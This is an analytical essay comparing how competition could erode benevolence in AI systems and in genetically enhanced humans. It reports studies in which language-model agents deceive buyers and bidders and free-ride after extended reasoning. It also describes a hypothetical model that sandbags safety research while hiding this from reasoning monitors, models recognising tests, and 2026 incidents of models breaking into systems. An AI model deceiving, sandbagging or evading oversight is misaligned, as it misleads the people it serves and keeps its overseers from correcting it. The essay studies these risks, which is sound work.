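Most of the false claims in the examples El and Zou print were small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description never mentioned. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave the toll as at least 78. These look more like careless embellishment than a plan to exploit anyone, although a model that embellishes whenever it helps is a little closer to the ruthless disposition than one that doesn't.

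El and Zou also asked people to choose between descriptions from the trained and untrained Llama models. People preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56%), so real people shared the simulated customers' preference. But participants didn't receive any products, so they couldn't return misdescribed ones or warn other buyers.

Like other training rewards, the customers' votes caused transmission change, because they selected pitches and no model died out. The comparison with an untrained model does not isolate the votes' effect on errors, because fine-tuning on randomly chosen pitches might have increased errors too.

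Training changed the models' weights, so the new habits would persist in later conversations of the same kind. El and Zou didn't test whether the models also became less honest in other tasks, but they cite Betley and colleagues, who found that training on a narrow set of unsafe examples could make models harmful or deceptive on other subjects. The closest human evidence is the set of 45 brief experiments in which competition slightly lowered moral behaviour. A better comparison would follow salespeople through years of commission work.

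### Agents that revise their own instructions

A firm can also adapt a model to competition by changing its written instructions, without retraining it. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each agent had accurate information about its own abilities, costs and deadlines, but the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders wrote. Another GPT-4o agent, which had access to that information, counted the false claims. After a session, an agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions once.

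The six models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. When their instructions didn't mention deception, they made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions before the revision, and in 90% to 98% after it. So most of the deception was present before the agents had learned anything from competing. The share of turns containing a false claim rose more clearly. For GPT-5, it rose from 64% to 78%, while its win rate rose from 6% to 48%.

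Ying and colleagues conclude that deception wins, but honest strategies also did well in some of their tests. When they steered the revision toward truthful strategies, Gemini won every contract, though about 40% of its turns still contained something false. But deceptive strategies carried over better to nine scenarios the agents hadn't seen before. Gemini and Qwen won every contract in those scenarios with deceptive strategies, while Qwen won 67% with its honest strategy.

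They also call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare newcomers using a different strategy can't displace. Their experiment can't establish this, because it had no reproducing population and only one revision. Clients also never discovered that a bidder had lied, so lying didn't damage a bidder's reputation. The experiment shows that these models readily adopt deception when it goes unpunished. It changed the models' instructions but not their weights. The agents usually deceived knowingly; when Gemini revised freely, it explicitly chose to deceive in 80% of turns.

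### Selection without anyone noticing

The clearest test of selection itself is *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026). Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic questions with five-digit numbers. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions each agent receives. Agents that ran out of money disappeared, and new agents replaced them, using reworded prompts from the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned the payment rule, whether their answers were right, or that they could go bankrupt, so none could plan around the rules.

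In one market, every answer, right or wrong, earned an agent 100 units, and every token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote cost one unit. An agent that started with 1,000 units and wrote 309 tokens per round, the initial average, would go bankrupt in the fifth round. After 25 rounds the average had fallen to 160 tokens, which would delay bankruptcy until the 17th round. Accuracy had fallen from 37% to 10%, even though wrong answers earned no more than right ones. Surviving prompts included "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word".

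Claude answers more accurately when it writes out its working, so selection for short answers removed the working and lowered accuracy. This is a correlated response, like the possible effect on kindness of selecting embryos for intelligence. In another market, where wrong answers cost 500 units and tokens were free, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control in which they removed two random agents each round. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, this might be chance, but it suggests that rewording tends to make prompts more careful. If so, selection in the token market overcame that tendency. In eight of the ten token-market runs, selection left only the descendants of a single founder in the final population.

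The experiment shows how a market could remove a good trait that nobody objects to, but it measures competence, so it doesn't show that markets make AI systems ruthless. If checking whether advice might hurt someone takes extra tokens, buyers who pay by the token and can't see whether the check took place could select against it without wanting anyone to be harmed. If they could tell checked advice from unchecked advice, they could select for the check, as the accuracy market did for correct answers.

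### Populations that become more generous

Competition made some AI populations more cooperative. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) is an early example, using models that are now old. Twelve agents each began with 10 units and took turns donating to partners they had never met. Recipients received twice the amount donated. Donors could see how generous the recipient had been in the previous round, and how generous the recipient's partner had been before that. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, so strategies passed between generations as text, with no change to the models' weights.

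Over ten generations, societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents grew richer on average, which in this game means they donated more. GPT-4o societies grew slightly poorer in all five runs, and Gemini 1.5 Flash societies showed no reliable trend. One first-generation Claude agent planned to open by donating 40%, and one tenth-generation agent planned to open with 62%. For comparable GPT-4o agents, the figures were 20% and 6%.

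Claude's success depended on how much the first generation donated. Cooperation developed in the three runs where first-generation donations averaged at least 50%, and failed in the two where they averaged 44% and 47%. When Vallinder and Hughes let donors pay to reduce a recipient's wealth, Claude societies did even better and almost never used this option. Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and impoverished each other.

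It is unclear how much of this was due to selection. New Claude agents often wrote more generous strategies than the survivors they had learned from, while new GPT-4o agents wrote less generous ones. Each model's own inclinations may therefore have caused part of the change, and the experiment had no control with random survivors to separate their effect from that of selection. The rise in donations also doesn't show that Claude agents came to care about each other, because their instructions told them to end with as many units as possible and generosity earned them a good reputation.

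*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) reports that attacks disappeared when simulated agents all survived but competed to reproduce, instead of competing to stay alive. The agents had no instructions on how to behave. Attacking a potential mate makes mating less likely, so this result, too, may reflect what the game rewarded.

### When the nice model dies out

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran evolutionary tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Most tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies (such as tit for tat) and two AI models. After every phase, successful players gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them. The models' prompts and weights stayed fixed, so any change in the population came from selection alone.

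The outcome depended on how long games lasted. With these payoffs, reciprocators earn more from each other than a permanent defector earns from them only if the chance of another round is above one half. When that chance was 75%, the population of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and the classic strategies didn't change. When it was 25%, Gemini cooperated on 2% of its moves and grew from two players to 16. GPT-4o mini cooperated on 96% of its moves and had died out by the third of five phases. The other eight players used a version of tit for tat that opens by defecting.

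GPT-4o mini, like Gemini, was told to maximise its score, but it kept cooperating when this no longer helped its score. This might have been a deep-seated tendency to cooperate or a failure to understand the game. Either way, selection removed it, as it would remove people who kept their word in a market full of cheats. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of these tournaments only once, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

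In another tournament, most players were AI models and games were usually long. Gemini, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku all cooperated in more than 92% of their moves. Gemini still gained two copies and GPT-4o mini lost one.

More recent models produced similar results. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini and two Gemini models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma under three styles of prompt. Agents in simulated populations of 12 inherited these assigned attitudes, and each population evolved until all its agents had the same one. When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, cooperation won most often in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. Aggression took over in 2% to 27% of runs, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

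Mistakes removed most of this advantage. When each move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite, aggression did better in all 12 combinations and took over in 14% to 40% of runs, but it usually still did no better than chance. In populations that started two-thirds aggressive and also had mistakes, aggression exceeded its starting share in only a few combinations, reaching 77% in the worst. In this study, a model's maker predicted the outcome better than the model's age did.

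### Crowds are harder than pairs

Anonymous users of a shared resource can't punish each other for cheating the way players in a two-player game can. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 people who let AI assistants act for them. Each person chose one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to act either selfishly or for the common good. People then tended to copy the model and attitude of others who were doing better. They couldn't copy the exact strategy, because people rarely know in detail what their assistant is doing.

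The assistants played three games. In the first they could contribute to a public good, in the second they could help avert a shared disaster, and in the third they could hold back from depleting a common resource. The table shows the population after about 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

| Game | Public-spirited users, groups of 4 | Groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
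|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

If attitude made no difference to success, random changes would keep the public-spirited share near half. Selection therefore barely affected attitudes toward the common resource in groups of four, but strongly favoured selfishness in all three games in groups of 64.

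The payoff rule explains part of the difference. In the public goods game, the contributions double and everyone shares them equally. A contributor gets back half of each unit in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64, and so loses nearly twice as much by contributing in the larger group. Willis and colleagues add that a small group sometimes consists entirely of public-spirited assistants, which then do very well and attract imitators. This almost never happens by chance in a group of 64.

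In this simulation, the users' instructions changed while the models' own values stayed the same, so the selfishness came from users imitating successful users. The same could happen with human employees, except that a lawyer or accountant may refuse to carry out a selfish instruction. The simulation left out communication, reputation and punishment, so it describes a market without the institutions that people normally use to protect shared resources.

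### More reasoning, less giving

Developers have also improved models by letting them reason at length before they answer. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested how this affects cooperation. In their public goods game, four players each decide whether to keep their money or put it into a pot that is doubled and split equally among all four. In the dictator game, one player decides how much money to give another, who can do nothing in return. Each model played each game 100 times.

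| Models, without and with extended reasoning | Contributes to the public good | Share given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% and 20% | 50% and 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100% and 2% | 47% and 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23% and 0% | 49% and 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both modes | 99% and 93% | 41% and 32% |

The dictator game comes closest to testing benevolence, since giving earns nothing. All four reasoning versions gave less than their non-reasoning counterparts but still gave away more than a quarter of their money. These pairs may differ in more than reasoning, because developers also train reasoning models differently. Li and Shirado therefore had GPT-4o itself work through the public goods game in steps. With 15 steps, it contributed only 33% of the time. In one trial, the model's own list of steps ended with ensuring its self-interest,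 so the reasoning may have changed how it interpreted the question.

These tests did not select among the models, but the results indicate what selection might do. When GPT-4o and o1 played repeatedly in mixed groups, o1 earned more by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions, so anyone who copied the highest earner would have copied o1. But all-o1 groups earned 740 points on average, less than a fifth of the 3,932 that all-GPT-4o groups earned, so competition between groups would have favoured GPT-4o.

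*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced a well-known human experiment with groups of seven AI agents. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. Each agent could also join an institution whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. The prompts gave the agents no goal, so the experiment is a better test of a model's own inclinations than games that tell it to maximise a score.

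The human participants had contributed about 18.3 tokens on average. Among the models without extended reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 and the other three contributed 14 to 15. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini contributed 5.4, and 69% of the time it gave a quarter of its tokens or less. People had punished each other more often than they had rewarded each other, while GPT-4o sustained cooperation without punishing anyone.

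But reasoning didn't always produce free riders. The newer o3-mini contributed an average of 11 tokens at its medium reasoning setting and always gave more than a quarter. At its high setting, it contributed slightly more on average but gave a quarter or less almost 30% of the time. Together with Claude 3.7's 93% in the other study, this suggests that whether longer reasoning makes a model selfish depends on how its developer trains it.

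Evidence on later models is indirect. In the bidding experiment, which included GPT-5, models with and without extended reasoning deceived about equally often. In Zúñiga Bolívar's simulations, asking a model to criticise and rewrite its strategies helped aggressive agents catch up with cooperative ones in all four models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, aggressive agents' earnings rose from 61% to 91% of what cooperative agents earned, and their share of takeovers rose from 2% to 23%. These agents were told to be aggressive, so the result shows that they reasoned better about how to follow that instruction, not that they chose aggression themselves. Neither of the studies that directly compared giving with and without reasoning used models released after early 2025, so it is unknown whether the strongest current models would give less after thinking longer.

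Human experiments don't settle which pattern to expect. Some have found that people who decide quickly give more than people who take their time, though psychologists dispute the explanation. In Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos's repeated games, however, groups with higher reasoning scores cooperated more, because cooperation earned them more. Judged by earnings, the o1 groups reasoned badly as well as selfishly, since they ended up far poorer than the GPT-4o groups.

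## Whether bad values can be noticed and corrected

Li and Shirado had o1 and GPT-4o each play the same game a hundred times and found that o1 gave away less. Unlike the models, a person would remember the earlier rounds, and might guess what the researchers were testing. In an essay of 30 November 2025, Beren Millidge drew on differences like this to argue that good values would be harder to ensure in enhanced humans than in AI systems. Kaarel Hänni, who posts on the forum LessWrong as kh, replied with a list of reasons to prefer human enhancement.

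### Millidge's case against enhanced humans

Millidge imagined laboratories making eggs and sperm from stem cells, editing and selecting among millions of embryos, and growing the chosen ones in artificial wombs. He guessed that each enhanced person would cost about $100,000, so a trillion dollars a year, roughly the scale of today's spending on AI data centres, would pay for ten million of them, about as many babies as are born in China each year. Everyone else would soon depend on the enhanced people's decisions.

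Millidge's case starts from what we already know about people. They want safety, power, pleasure and status for themselves, often at other people's expense. Clever sociopaths can plan betrayals and coups, and behave well while someone is watching. Wealth and power tend to make even decent people worse. Millidge pointed out that some humans already have the traits that writers on AI fear AI systems will develop.

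We also understand human minds less well than AI systems. AI developers know the rewards, data and learning method behind a model, even if they can't list everything it has learned. Neuroscientists don't know how the brain learns what to value, and a clinic that works only with genes must also predict character from DNA. AI researchers can test an idea about training by training many models, but a geneticist testing a genome would have to create a child and wait about twenty years. Studying existing people avoids that, but very few of them are at the extremes of human ability, and none are beyond those extremes.

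Developers can read the reasoning that many AI systems write out. Millidge expected that even if future systems reasoned in strings of numbers, researchers could decode much of it, because a system has to be able to use its own notes. They could also decode it without the system noticing. A person always notices a brain scanner, and scanners can pick up only a few simple images, words and decisions.

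Developers choose more and more of what a model learns from, and they can keep it in a simulation for as long as they like. Children find their own sources of information, and if they recognise a lesson as propaganda, they may come to believe the opposite. If a model develops a bad trait, its developer can pause it, train several copies in different ways, or try to alter the weights behind the trait. The developer can also restore an earlier version of the model, which isn't possible with a person.

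A developer has to get only one set of weights right and can then copy it across the economy. Every enhanced person would be different, so parents and teachers would have to succeed in teaching good values to each one. Millidge suspected that even clones with very similar upbringings would differ because of chance events in development.

Millidge asked what society would do if a tenth of a cohort turned out to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over. It could execute them, imprison them for life or try to re-educate them, but he thought all of these led towards dystopia. Most people have few qualms about shutting down or retraining an AI system, though he allowed that they might be wrong.

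A tenth is a deliberately alarming figure. In the earlier example, even a genetic correlation of −0.2 between intelligence and kindness made only about 0.6% of enhanced people ruthless. But even if we accept the figure, the question is hard because nobody would know which people were ruthless. Suppose a state gave ten million enhanced young adults the screening test described earlier, which detects 90% of ruthless people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The test would correctly flag 900,000 people, miss 100,000 and wrongly flag 450,000. A third of those flagged would be decent, and many of the rest would not have committed any crime.

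### Are human values special?

Millidge anticipated the objection that only humans can really have human values. He answered that the morals we most want AI systems to have are mainly cultural. Societies developed them because they needed cooperation, and passed them on largely through language, often against people's selfish drives. A language model trained on human writing can therefore learn them, and he observed that such models already grasp contemporary morality well.

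He added that human values have changed so much that most past societies would be appalled by ours. Enhanced people's values would presumably change too. We could declare that whatever they came to value was right, but then we would have no reason not to say the same about AI systems.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks only biological beings can have values. It is less convincing about motivation, because understanding morality doesn't make an agent act on it. A swindler usually knows that swindling is wrong. In Ying and colleagues' bidding experiment, Gemini explicitly chose to deceive in most of its turns.

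### Hänni's reply

Hänni accepted that the AI path has advantages but didn't discuss them, so the reply isn't an overall comparison of the two paths. Hänni mainly argued that if an entity's values depend fairly smoothly on how it is built, and people who grow up in today's societies have pretty good values, then slightly modified people in slightly modified societies should have pretty good values too. Hänni compared this to drawing a target around the place where an arrow landed. Shooting a similar arrow in a similar way is then a decent strategy for hitting the target again, but an AI system is a very different arrow, even though it shares some of our culture.

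The weak point is the word "smoothly". One commenter on *How to Make Superbabies* noted that AI agents trained with slightly different rewards can behave very differently, and suspected that brains might be similar. Another replied that personality is heritable, so small genetic differences can't completely randomize it. The reply supports Hänni for modest enhancement, but gives much less support for a genome with hundreds of edits, because no family has ever passed one on.

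Hänni also argued that people find it easier to empathise with beings like themselves, and to ask how they would want to be treated in the other's place. Most people already think it very wrong to kill or rob another human. Enhanced people would care about their relatives and friends, who would care about others in turn, so a few such links would connect almost everyone.

Another, less hopeful commenter on *How to Make Superbabies* argued that enhanced people might justify how they treat us by saying we are less intelligent, as people often do with animals. Someone replied that people with IQs above 160 haven't dismissed those below 100, and that most people think it wrong to kill or forcibly sterilise people with intellectual disabilities. Most do today, but in the twentieth century many American states forcibly sterilised such people, and Nazi Germany murdered them. Belonging to the same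 species has not reliably protected weaker people, though they have fared far better than animals.

Some of the protections Hänni describes don't depend on anyone's kindness. Enhanced and unenhanced people need the same environment and can use the same medicines. A law that stopped swindlers from manipulating a brilliant child's parents into giving up their property would also protect the Amish. Enhanced people would need food and a long upbringing, so employers couldn't replace everyone else with cheap copies of them. Ordinary workers could also follow what enhanced colleagues were doing, whereas AI systems might work together in a form that was too expensive to translate for humans. These protections would weaken if enhanced people gained enough power to rewrite the laws, although they would have to live under the new laws too.

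The distribution of power also matters. Hänni pictured enhanced people growing up in different families, schools and countries, with nobody controlling them all. One AI company, by contrast, might control a large share of the world's most capable minds. But Millidge's ten million enhanced people a year would require enormous investment, and if a state or a few companies ran the laboratories and raised the children, power would be concentrated. So the disagreement is partly about whether enhancement would happen through small clinics serving separate families, which would fit Hänni's argument, or through an industrial programme, which would fit Millidge's.

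Experiments on people are slow, expensive and often unethical, and Millidge and Hänni also draw opposite conclusions from this. Millidge counts it against enhancement because it makes values harder to study. Hänni counts it in favour because, together with limits on brain size and on the supply of helpful genetic variants, it keeps capabilities from getting far ahead. Both effects are real, so the outcome depends on whether our understanding of character would advance faster than the technology for changing intelligence. The present state of personality genetics suggests that it would not.

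Some of Hänni's list concerns things other than kindness. Hänni wrote that if enhanced people killed everyone else, it would be very bad but would still be a human future, which matters. A person can reasonably value the continuation of humanity in this way, though it would be little consolation to the victims. But humanity could continue whether or not competition left the survivors benevolent.

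### Ten people and ten copies

A commenter on Hänni's post thought it would be fine if 1% of enhanced people were psychopaths, because the others could deal with them and the psychopaths would have reasons to cooperate on problems that threatened everyone. The commenter argued that AI systems are different because people can change and copy them so easily that one careless project could ruin things for everybody.

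Whether variety is a danger, as Millidge thought, or a protection depends on how much harm one bad agent can do. Suppose that each enhanced person independently has a 10% chance of being ruthless, and that an AI model also has a 10% chance. We then create ten enhanced people, or run ten copies of the model. In both cases we should expect one ruthless agent on average, but the risks are very different:

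| | Ten enhanced people | Ten copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is ruthless | 65% | 10% |
| Six or more are ruthless | About 1 in 6,800 | 10% |

Enhanced people are much safer than AI copies if the decent majority can restrain the others, but less safe if a single ruthless agent can cause a catastrophe, for example by releasing an engineered virus. Persson and Savulescu argue that harming is easier than helping, which makes the top row more worrying than it first looks.

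The calculation assumes that people's flaws are independent. If every clinic used the same faulty genetic score, a whole generation could be a little less kind, and its members might not notice the flaw in each other. The commenter anticipated this problem in a thought experiment. They would happily hand the future to about ten clones of themselves, enhanced by 2 to 4 standard deviations, with different DNA variants edited in each so that the clones didn't all share a flaw. Developers could similarly use several different AI models to check each other, but models often share training data or learn from each other's outputs, so even models from different companies may share flaws.

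Ruthless people might also cooperate. A commenter on *How to Make Superbabies* asked what would happen if a group of enhanced children found and befriended each other. If 1% of Millidge's yearly cohort of ten million were psychopaths, that would be 100,000 people. They would have trouble trusting one another, but only a few would need to cooperate to form a conspiracy.

Selection requires differences, so it can't make a population of identical copies less kind. A varied human population always contains some people whom competition could promote for their ruthlessness, and a ruthless 1% could end up with more than 1% of the power. Among AI systems, selection works between different models. A ruthless person who outdid every rival would still be one person, but a ruthless model that earned more than its rivals could go from one copy to a million as fast as its owner could rent computers.

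### Inherited cruelty

Enhanced humans' similarity to us can also count against them, since they would share our cruelty too. One commenter on *How to Make Superbabies* wrote that nearly every human mind contains some sadism and will to power, and that strengthening these would be worse than building an AI that used our atoms for something else. On this view, a sadistic ruler might keep people alive to hurt them, which would be worse than extinction. The commenter added that AI companies are at least pushing their models towards benevolence. Enhanced children, the commenter argued, would need 5 standard deviations more empathy and 10 less sadism, and parents wouldn't choose this because such saintly children would make them feel like bad people.

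Another commenter replied that people don't seem to become more sadistic as they get smarter. The near-zero correlations between intelligence and dark traits fit this reply, but they describe averages, and one very capable sadist could do enormous harm. Using the psychopathy score from the earlier example to choose among ten embryos shifts that trait by only about 0.22 standard deviations, so enhancement would be hopeless if safety required a change of 10.

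AI systems didn't evolve to enjoy dominating rivals, which is an advantage. But they learn from human writing, which contains a lot of cruelty, and a sadistic owner could use even a model with no sadism of its own to cruel ends.

A third commenter wanted to solve the problem of AI values first and then let AI systems design laws that would make genetic enhancement safe. The commenter argued that people already treat each other badly, so giving some of them more ability without reforming institutions would make things worse by default. The proposal works only if people today can align AI. Many supporters of enhancement doubt that they can, which is why they want smarter people to work on the problem. The proposal also leaves open who would instruct the AI systems that wrote the laws.

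Several of these disagreements depend on how good people are today. One participant guessed that 99% are kind or at least harmless. Another guessed at most 90%, and expected at least 20% of Americans to support efforts to harm that participant or people they cared about. These guesses measure different things, since someone who would never hit a neighbour may still vote for a cruel policy.

A further comment makes all of them less reassuring. AI researchers don't trust a model merely because it behaves well while confined, and the commenter argued that we should treat people the same way. Most people we meet are nice, but most of them have little power and have to answer to others. Genetic enhancement could give some people a lot of power and leave few others able to hold them to account.

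*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* instead attributes leaders' cruelty to what they must do to hold power. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what someone would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The post argues that most leaders probably love some people and share most human tastes. But leaders who depend on a small group of supporters have to buy them off, crush rivals and suppress the public, whatever their private values. If this is right, raising kinder people would achieve little while the conditions for holding power stayed the same. Those conditions would also favor unscrupulous leaders, because someone with strong scruples would refuse to do such things and lose power to someone who didn't mind.

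### What developers can see

Millidge's case depends partly on developers being able to see what their models are thinking. After the break-ins of 2026, Anthropic could read its models' written reasoning and rerun parts of the episodes with different clues. Nobody could do that with a human who had broken in. Anthropic still found no single root cause, even though the models didn't seem to be hiding anything.

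A model that hid its motives would be harder to investigate. Suppose a model does worse work on safety research than on other research, and writes nothing in its reasoning that would alert a monitor. Suppose also that, on a set of coding tasks, it completes 16% of the items when its instructions describe the work as research into making AI more capable, but only 10% when they describe it as safety research.

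Reading such a model's thoughts would not expose it, but an experiment could, which fits Millidge's claim that AI is easier to experiment on. The model fails most items under either description, so a single failure would not be enough to expose it. If we treat the items as independent, a tester would need about 490 under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size by the usual statistical standard. Copies of a model can work through that many in parallel. A manager who suspected an employee of quietly slacking on certain projects might wait years for as much evidence, and the employee might notice what the manager was doing.

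The model might be holding back because it has ethical doubts about the work, for example if the task is to teach other models to deceive. It would still be misleading the people it worked for, but its motive would be closer to conscience than to ruthlessness. If its developer trained away the doubts along with the secrecy, the model would become easier to direct and perhaps less benevolent. It would be better to keep the doubts and teach the model to state them.

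Models may also suspect they are being watched, which makes bad values harder to notice. If evaluators run a model 1,000 times and see no bad behaviour, they can normally be 95% confident that it misbehaves in less than about 0.3% of such situations. But if the model considered that it might be in a test in 960 of those runs, and the evaluators trust only the other 40, they can rule out only rates above about 7% with the same confidence.

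That is the pessimistic reading, but a model can consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it, and a model that had the same suspicion in ordinary use might behave just as well. Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. During the break-ins of 2026, Mythos 5 kept reasoning that the real systems it was attacking were simulated.

Humans, like AI models, can hide their motives and recognise when they are being tested. Every candidate in a job interview knows they are being assessed, and no interviewer can find out what else the candidate was considering. Millidge is right that AI developers have better tools than an interviewer, but those tools would be much less reliable with a model that hid its motives or recognised its tests.

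### Who could correct bad values, and who would want to

A fault can be hard to correct even after a developer notices it. OpenAI found that Astra's gap had grown during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful actions, but it didn't find the exact cause. A developer in that position can restore an earlier version of the model, but would lose whatever useful skills the model had gained since, while its competitors kept theirs.

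Suppose a fault in a model will do $500 million of damage, and the developer expects to bear 10% of this through lawsuits and lost customers. Going back to the previous version would save the developer that $50 million but lose it $80 million in sales, so it makes more money by keeping the faulty model. If courts made it bear 20% of the damage, going back would save it $100 million, and it would do so, even though its technical ability to go back is the same in both cases. More intense competition would weaken its motive to go back, because customers would leave sooner if it offered an older model.

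The power to correct values and the motive to do so are often in different hands:

| Who | Power to correct | Motive to correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Great, while it controls the weights | Strong if customers suffer, weaker if only outsiders do |
| AI customer | Can change instructions or switch models | Weak if the model's ruthlessness is profitable |
| People whom an AI system harms | Little, except through courts and politics | Strong |
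| Parents of an enhanced child | Some, mostly in childhood | Usually strong, but ambition may weaken it |
| Enhanced adult | Some, through effort and reflection | Weak if ruthlessness pays |
| Courts and fellow citizens | Can punish conduct and remove people from office | Usually strong, unless they benefit |

Parents are a better safeguard than most AI customers, because a ruthless child may harm them before anyone else. They also act while a child's values are easiest to change. But the first parents to use strong enhancement may not be typical, and one commenter on *How to Make Superbabies* suspected that people eager to have enhanced children might be less interested in making them caring.

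Adults are harder to change. Two participants in that discussion argued about Adolf Hitler. One thought an exceptionally skilled listener could have turned even him away from killing through a few years of daily conversation. The other doubted this could work while he controlled Germany, and thought most lasting changes of values happen in childhood or adolescence. Nobody can test either claim. But a powerful adult can stop listening, whereas a model can't end its own retraining as long as the developer controls the machines it runs on.

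That control is also dangerous, because a developer can use the same methods that make a model kinder to make it more ruthless, and the change will reach every copy. A company close to bankruptcy might do this to win customers, and a government might order it for a war. Nobody could change ten million enhanced adults this way, because each would have to be persuaded, threatened or replaced, and some would refuse or tell the press.

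The advantages Millidge describes therefore belong to whoever holds the weights. If a developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, other people can retrain the model as they please. The developer can still restore its own good version but cannot recall the retrained copies.

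## How fast each process runs and who could slow it

A developer can restore an earlier model only after noticing a fault in the current one, and by then the next model may already be out. Parents and governments would have decades to watch an enhanced generation grow up. To compare the two processes, we have to convert an advantage per generation into an advantage per year.

### One model with two clocks

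Suppose ruthless agents have the same small advantage in every generation. The odds of ruthlessness are the number of ruthless agents divided by the number of all others, so a share of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. An advantage of s raises the natural logarithm of these odds by s per generation. Going from 1% to 50% means going from odds of 1/99 to odds of 1, so

generations needed = ln(99) / s

If s is 0.05, the odds that an agent is ruthless grow by about 5% per generation, and ruthless agents need about 92 generations to go from 1% of the population to half (ln 99 / 0.05 ≈ 4.6 / 0.05).

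| Advantage per generation (s) | Generations from 1% to 50% | At 25 years each | At three months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 460 | 11,500 years | 115 years |
| 0.05 | 92 | 2,300 years | 23 years |
| 0.2 | 23 | 575 years | 6 years |
| 0.5 | 9 | 230 years | 2 years |

These are illustrations, because nobody has measured s for either population. But generation time has a large effect. For ruthless enhanced people to reach half the population in 23 years, s would have to be about 5, so their odds would grow roughly 150-fold per generation. Nothing in the research on who becomes a leader suggests an advantage that large.

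In the model, reforming or replacing about 5% of ruthless agents in each generation would cancel their advantage while they are rare. Schools and courts would have 25 years to do this, while AI developers would have three months and so would have to correct about 18% a year.

Three months between model releases is close to recent practice. OpenAI still described its Astra model as upcoming on 18 August 2026, had launched it as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. But an update like GPT-6.2 Astra may change little about a model's character, so not every release counts as a generation for this comparison.

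### Where a constant advantage misleads

Laboratory generations of embryos would be much shorter than 25 years. If iterated embryo selection took six months per round, ten rounds would take five years. This wouldn't speed up competition, because s is zero for embryos in a dish. The danger is the side effect of selecting for intelligence. In the earlier example with a genetic correlation of −0.1 between intelligence and kindness, the number of ruthless people rose from 1,350 to 3,000 per million in a single cohort. Competition with s at 0.05 would need 16 generations, or 400 years, to produce the same increase. If the correlation were +0.1, one cohort would undo about 17 generations of competition.

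Influence can also shift between living adults. Suppose ruthless people hold 1% of the power in each cohort when its members start work, and the log odds of that share rise by 0.05 every year. After 40 years they hold about 7% of their cohort's power, but then they retire. If each new cohort starts at 1%, ruthless people's share of power across all age groups settles at about 3%. With careers of 100 years, it would settle at about 18%. Enhancement that greatly lengthened working lives could therefore weaken retirement as a check on ruthless people. Letting them choose their own successors would weaken it too.

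AI has few major lineages, so chance matters more. Biologists often use the Moran process, a model in which one member of a population copies itself at each step and the copy replaces a random member. Suppose five lineages compete this way and one is ruthless, with s at 0.05. That advantage raises its chance of eventually displacing the others from 20% to 22%. In a population of 1,000, the same advantage would raise a single ruthless member's chance from 0.1% to 4.9%. Selection among a handful of AI companies may therefore depend mostly on luck and on decisions by a few managers. Selection among the many prompts and customised versions that run on their models could be much more dependable.

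Retraining can outweigh all of this. If a company that ran 40% of all AI agents accidentally made them ruthless, the ruthless share could go from 1% to about 41% in one release. Competition with s at 0.05 would take 21 years to produce the same change. A good retraining could reverse it just as quickly, so the 23 years in the table could be much too high or much too low. Competition probably affects AI values more by influencing what developers train for than by gradually replacing kind models with ruthless ones.

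### How little time there is to learn

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months on largely software tasks.

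At that rate, the time horizon grows by about 80% between releases three months apart and tenfold in a year. If a court took two years to establish that a model had cheated people, newer models would by then have a time horizon about 100 times as long. A ruthless model that can work alone for longer can do more damage between checks, although a longer time horizon doesn't make a model's values worse.

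The doubling time seems to describe METR's tests fairly reliably. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, and one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

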